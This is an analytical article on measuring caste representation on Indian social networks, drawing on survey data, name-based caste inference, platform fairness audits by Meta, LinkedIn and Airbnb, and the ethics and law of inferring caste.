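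If officials checked the most common caste entries from the 2027 census by hand in each state, they could probably classify most of the population and get a rough OBC share. In Lokniti's 2024 survey, five groups (Chamars, Brahmins, Yadavs, Rajputs and Kurmis) accounted for 21% of respondents. The number of distinct entries makes the task look harder than it is, because one household's misspelling adds as much to that number as the whole Yadav community does. Baudh (2026) predicted in *Census 2027 will count caste*, before the questions came out, that people in the OBC and General categories would remain unseen in the data, which may be too pessimistic. Reliable counts of small communities would be much harder. The government would also have to publish the results, which it never did with the caste data from 2011.

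The census asks about both caste and digital literacy, and a table combining the two might be its most useful product for studies of social networks. It would show the caste makeup of people who are able to use a network.

### Who uses social networks?

For now, the Lokniti surveys are the best source on caste and social media. The 2019 survey gives each group's share of the people who used a network at all, even rarely. These figures are for 19 states:

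| | Facebook | Twitter | WhatsApp | Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper caste | 29% | 31% | 29% | 31% |
| OBC | 38% | 37% | 38% | 38% |
| SC | 13% | 12% | 13% | 11% |
| ST | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Muslim | 12% | 12% | 13% | 12% |
| Others | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Women (all groups) | 34% | 37% | 36% | 37% |

Caste representation was similar on Facebook and Twitter. Upper castes' share of users was about 1.4 times their share of the population on Facebook and 1.5 times on Twitter, while Scheduled Castes' share of users was roughly three-quarters of their share of the population on both.

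The OBC, SC and ST rows add up to a Reserved share of 56% for Facebook and 55% for Twitter, but this leaves out Muslims who are OBC. In the 2024 survey, roughly two-thirds of the Muslims who named a community came from artisan, service or other backward groups. If the same was true of Muslim users in 2019, the Reserved share was about 64% on Facebook and 63% on Twitter. Dividing Facebook's 64% by the 71% of adults who were Reserved in 2024 gives a representation ratio of about 0.9. SCs are underrepresented, but the large OBC group keeps the overall ratio close to parity.

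The gaps are wider for regular use. On Facebook, 35% of upper-caste voters were daily or weekly users, compared with 25% of OBCs, 21% of SCs and 19% of STs. The share among Muslims was 28%, higher than in every group except the upper castes and the small "others" group. On Twitter, 10% of upper-caste voters and 5% of SCs were daily or weekly users. The gap between men and women was similar in size, with 35% of men and 18% of women using Facebook at least weekly.

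About 63% of these Facebook users had studied beyond the tenth year of school, and 56% lived in villages. Caste-neutral names seem to be more common in and around cities, at least in Bihar's courts, so they may be somewhat rarer on a network like Facebook than one would expect by assuming that most Indian internet users live in cities.

Answers about Twitter need more caution than the rest. In 2019, 12% of voters said they used it. In 2024, 31% did, including those who used it "very rarely". The 2024 figure is hard to believe, and some respondents may have been thinking of tweets they had seen on television or in WhatsApp groups. If Dalits and upper castes overstate their Twitter use at different rates, the caste shares for Twitter are wrong too.

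The 2019 shares are also old, because the networks have grown enormously since then. The percentages of voters who said they used each one were:

| | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 32% | 55% |
| Twitter | 12% | 31% |
| WhatsApp | 34% | 64% |
| Instagram | 15% | 47% |
| YouTube | 31% | 64% |

The two surveys worded the answers slightly differently, but that could not explain such large increases. Lokniti-CSDS's *Media in India*, which came between them, fits the trend. It found in January 2022 that slightly over half of people aged 15 and above used no social media or messaging platform, compared with about two-thirds of voters in 2019.

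The published tables for 2024 do not break down use of the networks by caste, but their growth limits how overrepresented a group can be on the largest ones. If 64% of adults use WhatsApp, a group's representation ratio can be at most 1 / 0.64 = 1.6, even if all its members use it. In 2019, when 34% used it, the limit was 2.9. Small networks have no such limit in practice. Koo had fewer than 5 million users in a country of about 1.4 billion people, so all of them could have been upper-caste men.

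### Compared with whom?

Underrepresentation on Facebook looks very different if the comparison is with smartphone owners instead of all adults. In 2019, about a third of voters owned a smartphone, including 43% of upper castes but only 25% of SCs. If SCs were 17% of adults, they were therefore about 17 × 25 / 33 = 13% of smartphone owners. They were also 13% of Facebook users, so their representation ratio was 0.8 among adults and 1.0 among smartphone owners. The same calculation for other groups gives:

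| Group | Share of Facebook users | Share of adults | Ratio | Share of smartphone owners | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 13% | 17% | 0.8 | 13% | 1.0 |
| Upper caste | 29% | 21% | 1.4 | 27% | 1.1 |
| Women | 34% | 50% | 0.7 | 37% | 0.9 |

By this rough estimate, differences in smartphone ownership accounted for nearly all of the caste gap on Facebook in 2019. They also accounted for most of the gap between men and women, since 41% of men and 24% of women owned a smartphone.

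The right comparison depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether Facebook can stand in for Indian public opinion should compare its users with all adults, because the public includes Dalit women without phones. To find out whether Facebook itself puts off Dalits, a researcher should compare its users with people who could have joined. Even then, smartphone ownership partly reflects the platforms' appeal, since some people buy a phone to use WhatsApp. Comparing users with all residents, including small children, is seldom useful, but census tables often give only that total.

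When a network supports only some languages, it is also harder to compare its users' caste makeup with the population's, because the caste mix varies between states. Scheduled Tribes, for example, are numerous in some states and almost absent from others. The language limit hardly affects the comparison for women, who are about half the speakers of any language. Koo's accounts in 2021 were mostly in Hindi, English and Kannada, so the fairest comparison would be with adults who speak those languages, weighted by how many accounts used each one. Nobody has published the caste makeup of that population.

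Newer official data suggest that internet access explains less of the gap than it used to. *Unplugged and Unseen*, by CEDA, a research centre at Ashoka University, analyses a government telecom survey from early 2025. In rural India, 86.4% of upper-caste households (those not SC, ST or OBC) had internet access at home, compared with 78.4% of ST households, the lowest figure for any group. If people in connected homes were all equally likely to join a network, rural ST people would be about 9% less likely to be on it than rural upper-caste people, a much smaller difference than Lokniti found for Facebook in 2019.

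But a home with internet access may contain people who never use it, and women and girls may be the last to get the phone. It is better to measure whether each person has gone online recently. *Explaining Caste-based Digital Divide in India* (2021) does this using an official survey that also covers individuals, counting people who had used the internet in the previous 30 days. However, the data are from 2017–18, before much of the growth in internet use.

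Connection quality is still very unequal. CEDA reports that 20.4% of urban upper-caste households had optical fibre, compared with 12.8% of ST and 7.1% of SC households. Someone on a slow mobile connection can open an account and read posts but may struggle to upload videos, so the gap could affect how much each group posts more than how many accounts it has.

### A site where people state their caste

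The gaps were larger on Shaadi.com, the matrimonial site that Rajadesingan and colleagues studied. They sorted the 352 castes that members stated into broader groups, using the classification in a national household survey. SCs had a representation ratio of about 0.5 and Brahmins had one of 3.2. STs were also underrepresented, and other forward castes were overrepresented.

Rajadesingan and colleagues warn that their population figures are not definitive. The SC figure they used, 21.2%, is higher than the 17% in the census and in Lokniti's survey, probably because they analysed only Hindu profiles. Nearly all SC people are Hindus, so SCs are a larger share of Hindus than of Indians. The 2024 Lokniti survey had 3,323 SC respondents and 15,737 Hindus. If every SC respondent was Hindu, SCs made up 21% of the Hindus surveyed. Dividing the site's SC share by 17% instead of 21.2% would raise the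 ratio from 0.51 to 0.64 and make the site look more representative than it was.

Rajadesingan and colleagues suggest poverty and unequal internet access as reasons for the gaps. A matrimonial site also attracts a particular kind of user, families who want to search for a spouse beyond their acquaintances. Its data show that a large Indian website can have three times as many Brahmins as expected, even when no one's caste is guessed, but they can't be used to infer the makeup of Facebook or Koo.

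### Do the surveys agree with the estimates for Koo?

The surveys and the name-based estimates for Koo both show that women and SCs are underrepresented. On every network in the 2019 survey, these two groups were underrepresented and upper castes were overrepresented. But the gaps were much smaller in the surveys than in the Koo estimates.

Women probably made up a smaller share of users on Koo than on Twitter. They were 37% of Twitter's users in the survey, but only 14.1% of Koo's users by name and 7.7% of the Koo users who stated a gender. The two Koo estimates have different weaknesses, but both are far below the Twitter figure. A shortage of smartphones among women cannot explain their low share on Koo, since their representation ratio rises only from 0.28 to 0.38 when the comparison is with smartphone owners.

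Women's share was lower among Koo's newest accounts than among its oldest, but in the surveys it rose between 2017 and 2019, from 30% to 34% on Facebook and from 33% to 37% on Twitter. One possible reason is that Koo's later users joined during a political campaign, while the bigger networks were spreading gradually through the population. Small changes in the surveys are not very reliable. The ST share of Twitter's users fell from 10% to 6% in the same two years, but this is more likely to be chance than a real decline, because only 5% of the 2017 respondents used Twitter.

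There are no self-reported caste data from Koo. About 63% of Twitter's users were Reserved by the estimate above, compared with 14.2% of Koo's users when classified by name. If the Koo figure was right and Koo drew its members from people like Twitter's users, a General user would have been about ten times as likely to join Koo as a Reserved user. The BJP ministers' campaign may have appealed more to upper castes, but a factor of ten is hard to believe when the party was winning national elections with the votes of many OBCs.

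Suppose instead that Koo had the same caste makeup as Twitter. Even if the model never labelled a General user Reserved, it would have recognised only 14.2 / 63 = 23% of the Reserved users. That is very low for a model that got 72% of its test names right, though names shared between castes could have lowered the rate a lot. Koo was probably more upper-caste than Twitter, and the model probably also missed a large share of Koo's Reserved users.

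## How have platforms measured groups they do not ask about?

Meta, LinkedIn and Airbnb have each checked whether their services treat racial groups in the United States differently, although they don't know most users' race. They had complete records of what users did and saw, and could ask users questions directly. They also tried to stop anyone, including their own staff, from looking up an individual's race. An Indian network could copy much, but not all, of this for caste.

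### Meta's estimates and surveys

In 2010, Facebook's researchers estimated the racial makeup of its American users from their names, as Chang and colleagues described. In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, announced two ways to compare racial groups' experiences of its products. It planned to estimate users' race from surname and ZIP code with BISG, and to invite users to state their race in a survey outside its own apps (Meta, 2021). *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) gives the technical details.

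The survey asked Instagram users one voluntary question. To protect the answers, Meta split each one among several outside organisations. In a simplified version, software records a Black respondent as 1 and anyone else as 0. It then breaks each 1 into two random-looking numbers that add up to 1, such as 58 and −57, and each 0 into two that add up to 0. It sends one number to each of two organisations. Neither can work out the answer from its own number, but if each totals the numbers it holds, the two totals add up to the number of Black respondents. The same approach can produce averages for each group. The answers stay secret as long as the organisations don't pool their data, but people who answer may still differ from those who don't.

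### Meta's ad-delivery system

The Justice Department sued Meta over discrimination in how it delivered housing ads, and they settled in June 2022. Meta had to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta introduced the system for housing ads in January 2023 and for job and credit ads later that year.

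Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that the system estimates how an advertiser's chosen audience divides by age, gender and race. Users state their age and gender when they sign up, so only race needs BISG. After each batch of showings, the system compares the audience with the people who have seen the ad so far. If too few women have seen it, the system raises the ad's score in auctions where showing it is likely to correct the balance.

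The part of the system that adjusts the scores receives group totals with random noise added and a summary of each user's past activity, but not anyone's age, gender or race. Meta trains it in simulations to recognise which adjustments tend to bring the totals closer to their targets. It works better for widely shown ads because it can adjust the scores more times. With batches of 15, an ad shown 15,000 times allows 1,000 rounds of adjustment, while one shown 150 times allows only 10.

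Meta measures the remaining imbalance as the smallest fraction of showings that would have to go to another group for the two mixes to match. If an audience is 60% White, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, and the showings are 66%, 11%, 14% and 9%, the imbalance is 6%. The settlement set targets for how many housing ads must stay within 10% and within 5%. The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's results independently. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) gives these figures for ads shown at least 300 times between May and August 2023:

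| Measure | Largest imbalance allowed | Ads that had to meet it | Ads that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 84.8% | 93.5% |
| Sex | 5% | 73.4% | 86.7% |
| Estimated race | 10% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| Estimated race | 5% | 52.6% | 57.6% |

Meta met every target, though 42% of the ads still had a racial imbalance of more than 5%.

The race figures are also less certain than they look, because Meta assigns labels by applying a 50% cut-off to BISG probabilities. Suppose the labels correctly identify 60% of Black users and wrongly label 5% of other users as Black, both in the audience and among those who saw the ad. If Black people's share of those who saw the ad was nine percentage points below their share of the audience, the measured gap would be only about five points, and the ad could pass the stricter test. Imana and colleagues write that it isn't clear whether Meta's system accounts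 for BISG's errors.

Sampling also affects the results, because Meta estimates each audience from at most 5,000 people. When Guidehouse tested the calculation on simulated users, 39.2% of ads were within 5% on race using the whole audience, compared with 43.6% using Meta's sampling. Many of the simulated ads were close to the 5% limit, so the effect on real ads may be smaller.

Another objection, raised in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, is that the settlement's targets count showings rather than people. If Meta showed an ad for a flat to the same ten women ten times each, and to a hundred men once each, the showings would be evenly split, but ten times as many men would have seen it. The evaluation concludes that Meta could comply without giving individuals meaningfully better access to housing. A network that tried to show job ads to more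 Dalits would face the same problem.

The Justice Department said a court would oversee the system through 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept it running since.

### LinkedIn's encrypted estimates

LinkedIn invites its American members to state their race, and about 6% have done so. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S.* (Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives that the company rejected. It considered guessing race from the affiliations that members list, but decided against it because affiliations are unreliable and it did not want to assign anyone a race. It also tried to correct the survey results statistically for who answers, but the corrected results got only the direction of the gaps right, not their size.

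LinkedIn settled on a method that combines the survey with BISG and divides the work between two of its own teams. Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, give the steps:

1. The testing team calculates each member's probability of belonging to each racial group. Before it adds the survey answers, it randomly changes about 5% of them, so that nobody can be sure that a recorded answer is real. It also lowers very high probabilities, which makes survey answers hard to distinguish from estimates.
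2. Both teams encrypt the members' ID numbers in a way that lets them match records without seeing whose they are.
3. The product team encrypts its own data, such as how useful each member's search results were. The encryption allows the testing team to do arithmetic on the numbers without reading them.
4. The testing team multiplies each encrypted number by the member's racial probabilities, adds up the results for each group and sends back the totals.
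5. The product team decrypts the totals, and the teams delete the individual records.

Members can opt out. The encryption hardly affects accuracy. In a test on artificial data, Osoba and colleagues measured a true gap of 0.3400 as 0.3397. But they estimate that testing the software cost at least ten times as much as it would have for a similar system run by a single team.

Researchers have checked two LinkedIn systems for differences between racial groups. One ranks members, and they found no sign that it placed Black, Hispanic and Native American members too low or too high in the top six positions. The other recommends items to members, and they found no statistically significant difference in recommendation quality between six racial groups.

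These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem. LinkedIn uses the same kind of weighted estimate that Chen and colleagues found could understate racial gaps in mortgage lending. Members whose name and address say little about their race count towards every group, which makes the groups look alike. LinkedIn's test also reports a difference only if the groups' margins of error don't overlap, a stricter requirement than testing the difference directly. The margins leave out the uncertainty in BISG itself.

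In the study, LinkedIn estimated that 23.3% of White members and 21.9% of Black members held senior jobs. An earlier analysis that used only answers to a voluntary survey put the figures at 34.6% and 33.4%. The gap between the groups was about the same, but people who answered seem to have been roughly one and a half times as likely to hold senior jobs as members in general. A caste survey that attracted the same kind of respondent would probably overcount the upper castes.

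### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Airbnb started Project Lighthouse in 2020, after Black travellers described hosts turning them away. In *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*, Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) explain that the company decided to measure perceived race because a host who discriminates acts on the race they think a guest is. A guest's own answer to a survey would be the wrong measure whenever it differed from the host's perception.

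Airbnb gives guests' photos and first names to an outside research partner, whose staff record the race they perceive. One-way encryption prevents Airbnb from linking these labels back to accounts. The company also has to keep anyone from using booking records to find out how the partner labelled a particular guest. For example, if only one guest had one accepted request and two rejected ones, anyone who knew this could pick out that guest's record. Airbnb therefore makes the records less precise, or drops some details, until each is identical to several others. If all the guests in such a set had the same perceived race, someone who knew a guest was in the set would still learn that guest's label, so Airbnb changes some of the labels.

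These precautions are meant to prevent someone from targeting guests by race on a large scale. A person who wanted to target one guest could look at the photo. Basu and colleagues found that with the precautions, the smallest change the company could reliably detect was up to 20% larger, which it could offset with a larger sample.

The first results covered 2021 and came from a random sample of 750,000 booking requests, according to Fortune (2022). Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) compares them with 2023:

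| Perceived race | Successful bookings, 2021 | Successful bookings, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Latino or Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |

The gap in booking success rates between Black and White guests fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, which Airbnb describes as nearly halving. The relative difference shrank less, with Black guests' bookings failing 1.46 times as often as White guests' in 2021 and 1.37 times as often in 2023. Most of the drop in the percentage-point gap came from bookings failing less often for everyone. Airbnb credits changes such as letting more guests book without a host's approval and making it harder for hosts to overlook requests, but it did not publish a comparison that isolates their effects.

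The measure also doesn't isolate discrimination by hosts. Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino were less likely to have reviews from earlier stays, and guests without reviews have more trouble booking. The partner also sees more than the host does, because Airbnb now hides a guest's photo until the booking is confirmed. A host who has to approve a request may have only a name to go on, and won't be able to infer race from the names of some guests whom the partner labels Black from a photo.

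### Stated caste or perceived caste?

Researchers need users' stated caste to count the Dalits on a network, but they need perceived caste to test whether people who see only a name discriminate. A test of moderators, for example, should record the caste of a Dalit called Kumar as unknown, because the moderators couldn't tell it from the name.

An audit of recommendation software may need to measure both users' caste and the caste their surnames suggest, because the software can disadvantage Dalits because of whom they know or how other users react to their surnames. A network with both measures could separate these effects. If Dalits called Kumar have as much reach as other Kumars, and Dalits called Paswan have less, other users are probably reacting to the name. If Dalit Kumars have as little reach as Paswans, the cause is probably something other than the name. The comparison would also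 help a researcher choose between weighting by probability and BIRDiE.

Perceived caste is much easier to measure. A partner could show names, without accounts or photos, to people from the same region as the users who see the posts, and record how many of them read each name as Dalit, OBC or upper-caste. People would need the option to answer "can't tell", because some names are caste-neutral. The partner wouldn't need to check the labels against anyone's real caste, because a mistaken impression can lead to discrimination just as easily as a correct one. It would need to check how far people agree and repeat the exercise in each region.

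### What a caste version would need

Meta acknowledges that there is often no established way to measure characteristics other than race, and that measuring them may raise more serious privacy problems. Airbnb has added caste to its anti-discrimination policy, but its Project Lighthouse measures only perceived race, and only in the United States. Shaadi.com's members state their caste, but the shares given earlier still came from outside researchers who collected profiles, not from the company.

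Measuring caste with this method would require agreed categories. Osoba and colleagues argue that their method depends on the standard racial categories used by the US government and census, and that no technology can fix a measurement of groups that people define differently. They doubt that it would transfer easily to Europe, where the relevant groups vary by country. India falls between the two, since it has official counts of Scheduled Castes (SC) but no single OBC list. A network would therefore do best to start by comparing SC users with everyone else.

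The same comparison would also work with *outkast*'s 2011 counts by surname and state, because a network often knows roughly where its users live. If enough users stated their caste, the company could calculate how common each surname is among its own SC users and adjust the counts. LinkedIn is considering a similar use of its survey.

LinkedIn's division of work between two internal teams might not reassure a Dalit user who distrusts the company as a whole. Splitting answers among outside organisations, as Meta did, would probably suit caste better, particularly if one of them already had experience asking about caste, as Lokniti does. Privacy technology would still leave some dangers, as Partnership on AI's *Eyes Off My Data* points out about methods that add noise to group statistics. For example, a company could publish only totals and still use them to decide that Dalits are not worth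 advertising to.

The hardest part is getting people to answer. One option is to add the noise on the user's own phone, so that the network never receives a reliable answer. The app could ask whether the user belongs to a Scheduled Caste, then send the true answer with a probability of 80% and the opposite answer otherwise. If 15% of respondents were SC, the network would receive

0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 29%

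Rogan and Gladen's correction converts the 29% of "yes" answers back into the true share, (0.29 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 15%. The company knows these error rates exactly because it chose them, unlike the error rates of a caste model. Only 0.12 / 0.29 = 41% of the people recorded as SC would really be SC, so a leaked "yes" would prove little about anyone.

With 10,000 respondents, the noise would widen the margin of error from ±0.7 percentage points for plain answers to about ±1.5. Getting back to ±0.7 would take about 45,000 respondents, and a large network could easily invite that many. But users would have to understand the method and believe that the app follows it, and the correction can't make up for Dalits who refuse to answer.

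A survey of the general public, like Lokniti's, doesn't need the company's cooperation and works well for a network as large as Facebook. Koo was too small for this method. In early 2021 its 4.7 million users were about 0.5% of Indian adults, so a survey of 20,000 adults would have found only about 100 of them, too few to estimate the Scheduled Caste share to within five percentage points. Koo could have invited thousands of its users to take a survey of its own.

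## Should anyone infer caste from names?

Researchers infer caste from names to expose discrimination, but a landlord could use the same software to discriminate. The best defence of the practice applies to estimates for large groups, such as all the users of a network, but not to labelling individuals, because a caste label can harm a person whether it is right or wrong.

### Evidence of exclusion

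An institution that keeps no data on caste can easily claim to be free of it. If a Dalit employee complains that her company never promotes Dalits, the managers can reply that they don't know anyone's caste, and she has no figures to prove them wrong. Asking the employees would be the best way to get figures, but usually only the company can do that, and a company that excludes Dalits has little reason to. Names are often public, so outsiders can study them without permission, as Bhupatiraju and colleagues did with the judges and petitioners of the Patna High Court.

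Laohaprapanon and Sood wrote that they released *outkast* so people could "assess, highlight, and fight unfairness". Vahini and colleagues hoped their results would help policymakers.

This argument depends on accurate estimates. For Koo, the estimated Reserved share ranged from 7% to 44% under plausible error rates, and a company accused on such evidence could fairly dispute it. Bad estimates can also protect an institution. For example, summing probabilities can make a network with few SC users look almost representative, and its owners could cite that as proof of fairness.

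### Screening and exposure

Gautam and colleagues warn that identifying members of persecuted groups from their names can endanger them, especially in surveillance. Vahini and colleagues admit that their technology "can be used to enforce discrimination" and ask researchers to use it with caution. A landlord or employer who wants to exclude Dalits will ignore that request.

Someone who wants to discriminate doesn't need accurate labels. In *outkast*'s counts, 31% of people called Lal are SC. A landlord who turned away every Lal would reject about two other people for each SC applicant, and might accept that. A researcher who counted every Lal as SC would have a useless estimate.

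Software that infers caste from names can help people discriminate, even though Indians already read caste from surnames. As defenders of these tools could argue, a prejudiced landlord in Patna with three applicants from Bihar would usually learn little from it. But a company with 50,000 applications would learn more, and so would someone in Chennai who doesn't know Bihar's surnames. The software also lets a hostile stranger search a network's whole membership for people to abuse.

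Some social media users are openly hostile to lower castes. In *Understanding the Prevalence of Caste*, Kirasur and Jhaver (2024) studied 50 accounts on X that represent upper-caste groups. The accounts portrayed their own castes as superior and as the true victims of oppression, and attacked policies that help lower castes. Kirasur and Jhaver do not report that any of them used software to identify Dalits, but they cite other research showing that hate speech and calls for violence against lower castes remain common on social media.

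Inference can also undo the protection that people sought when they dropped a caste surname. A surname table poses little threat to a Dalit called Ramesh Kumar, because only 12% of Bihar's Kumars are SC, but records that link him to his family are more dangerous. The engineering exam results that Vahini and colleagues used list each candidate's parents, so a program could find that Ramesh Kumar's father is called Paswan.

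Other people drop their surname because they reject caste altogether, like the members of the rationalist group Tarksheel. A classifier still assigns them a caste. Rejecting caste doesn't stop other people from discriminating against them, or cancel the advantages of an upper-caste upbringing. That is a good reason to include them in a total, but not to keep a record of each person's supposed caste.

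Gautam and colleagues, who object even to inference meant to promote fairness, point out that people whom a system mislabels must seek a correction themselves. Users who don't know that a caste label exists can't do that. Gautam and colleagues also remind researchers that they can refuse to do such a study, or use interviews and case studies instead. Interviews can show how a network treats Dalits, but they can't measure how many Dalits use it.

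### What anti-caste scholarship adds

Kirasur and Jhaver describe research by Vaghela and colleagues on Dalit engineers in the computing industry. The engineers used social media to find one another, but many stayed anonymous or chose their connections carefully so that people at work would not learn their caste. Unlike a survey, a classifier that infers caste from names doesn't let people choose whether to disclose it.

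Other anti-caste writers give reasons to measure who is missing from a network. B. R. Ambedkar, the Dalit jurist who led the drafting of India's constitution, described castes as groups that had closed themselves off from others. The political theorist Gopal Guru argues that caste dominance also works through exclusive spaces. If they are right, a network with almost no Dalits may be one of the places where caste operates, and data on its membership could help show how. Neither was writing about software that guesses caste, so neither should be counted as a supporter of it.

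Ambedkar's work also suggests an objection to the labels used for Koo. He saw caste as graded inequality, in which most groups rank below some and above others. The labels General and Reserved reduce this to two levels.

An auditor could reduce the danger by studying the dominant castes instead. Kirasur and Jhaver studied groups that declared their caste, so they did not have to infer it. An auditor could count surnames that only upper castes use. If 60% of a Bihar company's managers had such surnames, in a state where upper castes are 15–20% of the population, that would be strong evidence of exclusion, and the auditor would not have labelled anyone Dalit. Identifying a Trivedi as upper-caste also exposes him to far less danger than identifying a Paswan as SC. This method can't measure the Dalit share, and it needs a list that separates upper castes from OBCs, which *outkast* does not provide.

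### Publishing totals only

A common compromise is to publish only totals, never individual labels. A total for a whole network is fairly safe, because nobody can use it to work out a particular user's caste. But this compromise also allows totals for each surname, like those *outkast* has always used, and anyone can apply those to a person with that surname.

appeler's *Outkast Documentation* used to describe the software as a library "for inferring caste from Indian names". Version 2, released in August 2026, calls itself a table lookup and "not a classifier". Its instructions tell users not to label people, make decisions about them or fill in a missing caste. The basic operation is the same, though.

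The new version does release less. Besides withholding figures for groups of fewer than 100 people, it no longer gives totals for a whole state or the whole country. With those totals, users could sometimes work out the withheld figures. Suppose a state total showed 1,000 people with a surname, 400 of them SC, and the published birth years added up to 997 people, 397 of them SC. Then the three people in the withheld birth years must all be SC.

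These limits protect people in the census data more than the people whose names someone looks up. If 495 of the 500 people in a published combination are SC, the software still returns 99%. Common Dalit surnames are the most likely to pass the threshold. A higher threshold would hide more of these surnames but make the table less useful to honest researchers. According to *outkast*'s documentation, raising the threshold to 200 would cut the share of census records in the table from 83% to 76%.

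The redesign already makes work harder for those researchers, who now need each user's state and birth year. Many networks' public profiles show neither. The ban on filling in a missing caste also seems to cover much of what name-based audits do. Adding up the proportions for thousands of users fits the new rules better because it labels no individual user, but the instructions do not specifically permit it.

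None of this stops a landlord who is determined to use the software. Its MIT licence lets people use it for any purpose, so the instructions have no legal force under the licence. appeler acknowledges that it can't withdraw data from older releases, and anyone who kept version 1 still has the national table.

The records behind the table are a bigger problem. Laohaprapanon and Sood posted the individual census records in an online archive. Each record gives a household head's name, parents' names, age, gender, village council and social category. Anyone who has the records can look up a listed person's caste category without inferring it, so withholding small groups in the software does not protect the people in the archive.

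### Releasing code without data

Vahini and colleagues released the code that collects their data, but not the data, to keep personal information private. This stops a casual visitor from downloading a file that lists hundreds of thousands of exam candidates and their caste categories. It does little to stop anyone who can program, because the code can collect the same records for as long as the exam results stay online. The rest of the code could then help them train a caste classifier.

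The decision also makes the study harder to check. Vahini and colleagues could have avoided much of this difficulty by publishing a confusion matrix, which has only four numbers for two caste groups and identifies nobody. For checks that need the names, they could have given access to selected researchers who agreed not to share them.

### Would removing surnames help?

A report commissioned by the Indian government recommended in 2021 that civil service interview panels not see candidates' surnames, which can reveal caste, and Bihar's recruitment commission adopted similar measures. The independent researcher Mohit Nirmender argues in The India Forum's *Algorithms Don't Need Your Surname to Guess Your Caste. That's a Problem* (2026) that hiding surnames will not stop software from inferring caste. A hiring program that learns from past decisions can pick up caste from an applicant's address,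 school, father's occupation and gaps in employment.

Several weak clues to caste can combine into a strong one. Suppose 20% of applicants are Dalits, or one for every four others, and a certain postcode, a certain type of school and a gap in employment are each twice as common among Dalits as among others. If the three clues are independent within each group, the ratio of Dalits to others is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as high among applicants with all three. That is two Dalits for every non-Dalit, so such an applicant has a 67% chance of being a Dalit. In practice the clues overlap, since children from the same area often attend the same schools, so the real figure would be lower.

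Nirmender's case is plausible, but he illustrates it with imagined candidates and reports no test of Indian hiring software. Some of his other examples are about how language models treat names. In one, ChatGPT changed a researcher's surname from Singha to Sharma, a surname more common among dominant castes. That is evidence that a model can respond to surnames, but not that it can work out caste without them.

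He also claims that the bias was never really about the surname, but one of his own sources is evidence against this. In Thorat and Attewell's hiring experiment, where only the surnames differed, applicants with Dalit surnames got interviews at about two-thirds the rate of applicants with upper-caste surnames. Hiding the surnames would have removed that gap, though it would not have helped a Dalit applicant whose school or address also counted against her.

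Removing names is therefore worthwhile when people screen applications, but caste can still affect the decision. It can also make discrimination harder to detect if nobody keeps a separate record for auditors. A company could hide names from its hiring software while an outside organisation held applicants' stated castes and compared the results for each group. The software would then have no direct access to caste, and the auditor would not have to guess it.

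### Indian law

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 protects all digital data about identifiable people, with some exceptions. A 2019 draft listed "caste or tribe" as sensitive data, but the final Act has no category for sensitive data and does not single out caste. A caste label on a named account should count as personal data even if it is wrong, since it is still about that user, but a total for the whole network should not.

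Most of the Act is not yet in force. Its main duties begin on 13 May 2027, and until then older privacy rules from 2011 still apply, as Nishith Desai Associates' *A New Dawn* explains. Their list of sensitive data includes passwords, finances, health and biometrics, but not caste.

Enforcement is not ready either. Companies that want to manage people's consent on their behalf could apply to the new Data Protection Board from 13 November 2026, according to *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026). But the government had still not finalised the Board's appointments the next day, according to a ministry official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

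Once the main provisions apply, a study like the one on Koo could rely on two exceptions. The first covers data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. A display name on an open profile probably qualifies. It is less clear that an inferred caste does, because a woman who calls herself Sunita Kumari has made her name public but not her caste. IAPP's *Scraping public data in India* says the law and the government's statements on public data send mixed signals. Darugar and Rajkotwala (2026), in *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act*, argue that the exceptions do not give blanket permission to train AI on such data, and call for clearer limits on its large-scale use.

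The second exception suits name-based estimates better. According to DPDP Wiki's *Section 17*, the Act does not apply to data processing necessary for research or statistics, if it meets official standards and nobody uses the data "to take any decision specific to" the person concerned. An academic who labelled names, published the totals and deleted the labels would have a good claim to this exception. A network that used the labels to promote particular users' posts probably would not, even if it meant to help Dalits.

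A company's internal audit falls between these cases. BioSpectrum India's *Can DPDPA's Research Exemption Power Private Sector Breakthroughs?* (2025), an article about medical companies, predicts a narrow reading of the exemption for private, profit-driven research unless it has a clear public benefit. A fairness audit has a better claim to the exemption than most commercial research, but no court has settled the question.

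The Act offers less protection against the state. The government can exempt its own agencies completely for reasons such as security and public order, so an exempt police unit could infer the caste of protesters without breaking this law.

### European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including racial or ethnic origin and religious beliefs. Processing these data requires a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent or certain kinds of research.

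This protection covers some inferences. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that publishing the name of an official's partner could indirectly reveal the official's sexual orientation, so the stricter rules applied. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the rules apply whether or not the information is correct. By the same reasoning, the rules should cover an ethnicity that a researcher infers from a name.

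Caste is not on the GDPR's list of special categories, and whether it falls under one of the listed categories remains unsettled. There are good arguments that it does. People inherit caste, and in *Chandhok v Tirkey* (2014) a British appeal tribunal held that caste could sometimes count as ethnic origin under Britain's equality law. An SC label also reveals something about religion, because SC status depends on it. A careful researcher in Europe would therefore treat inferred caste as special-category data.

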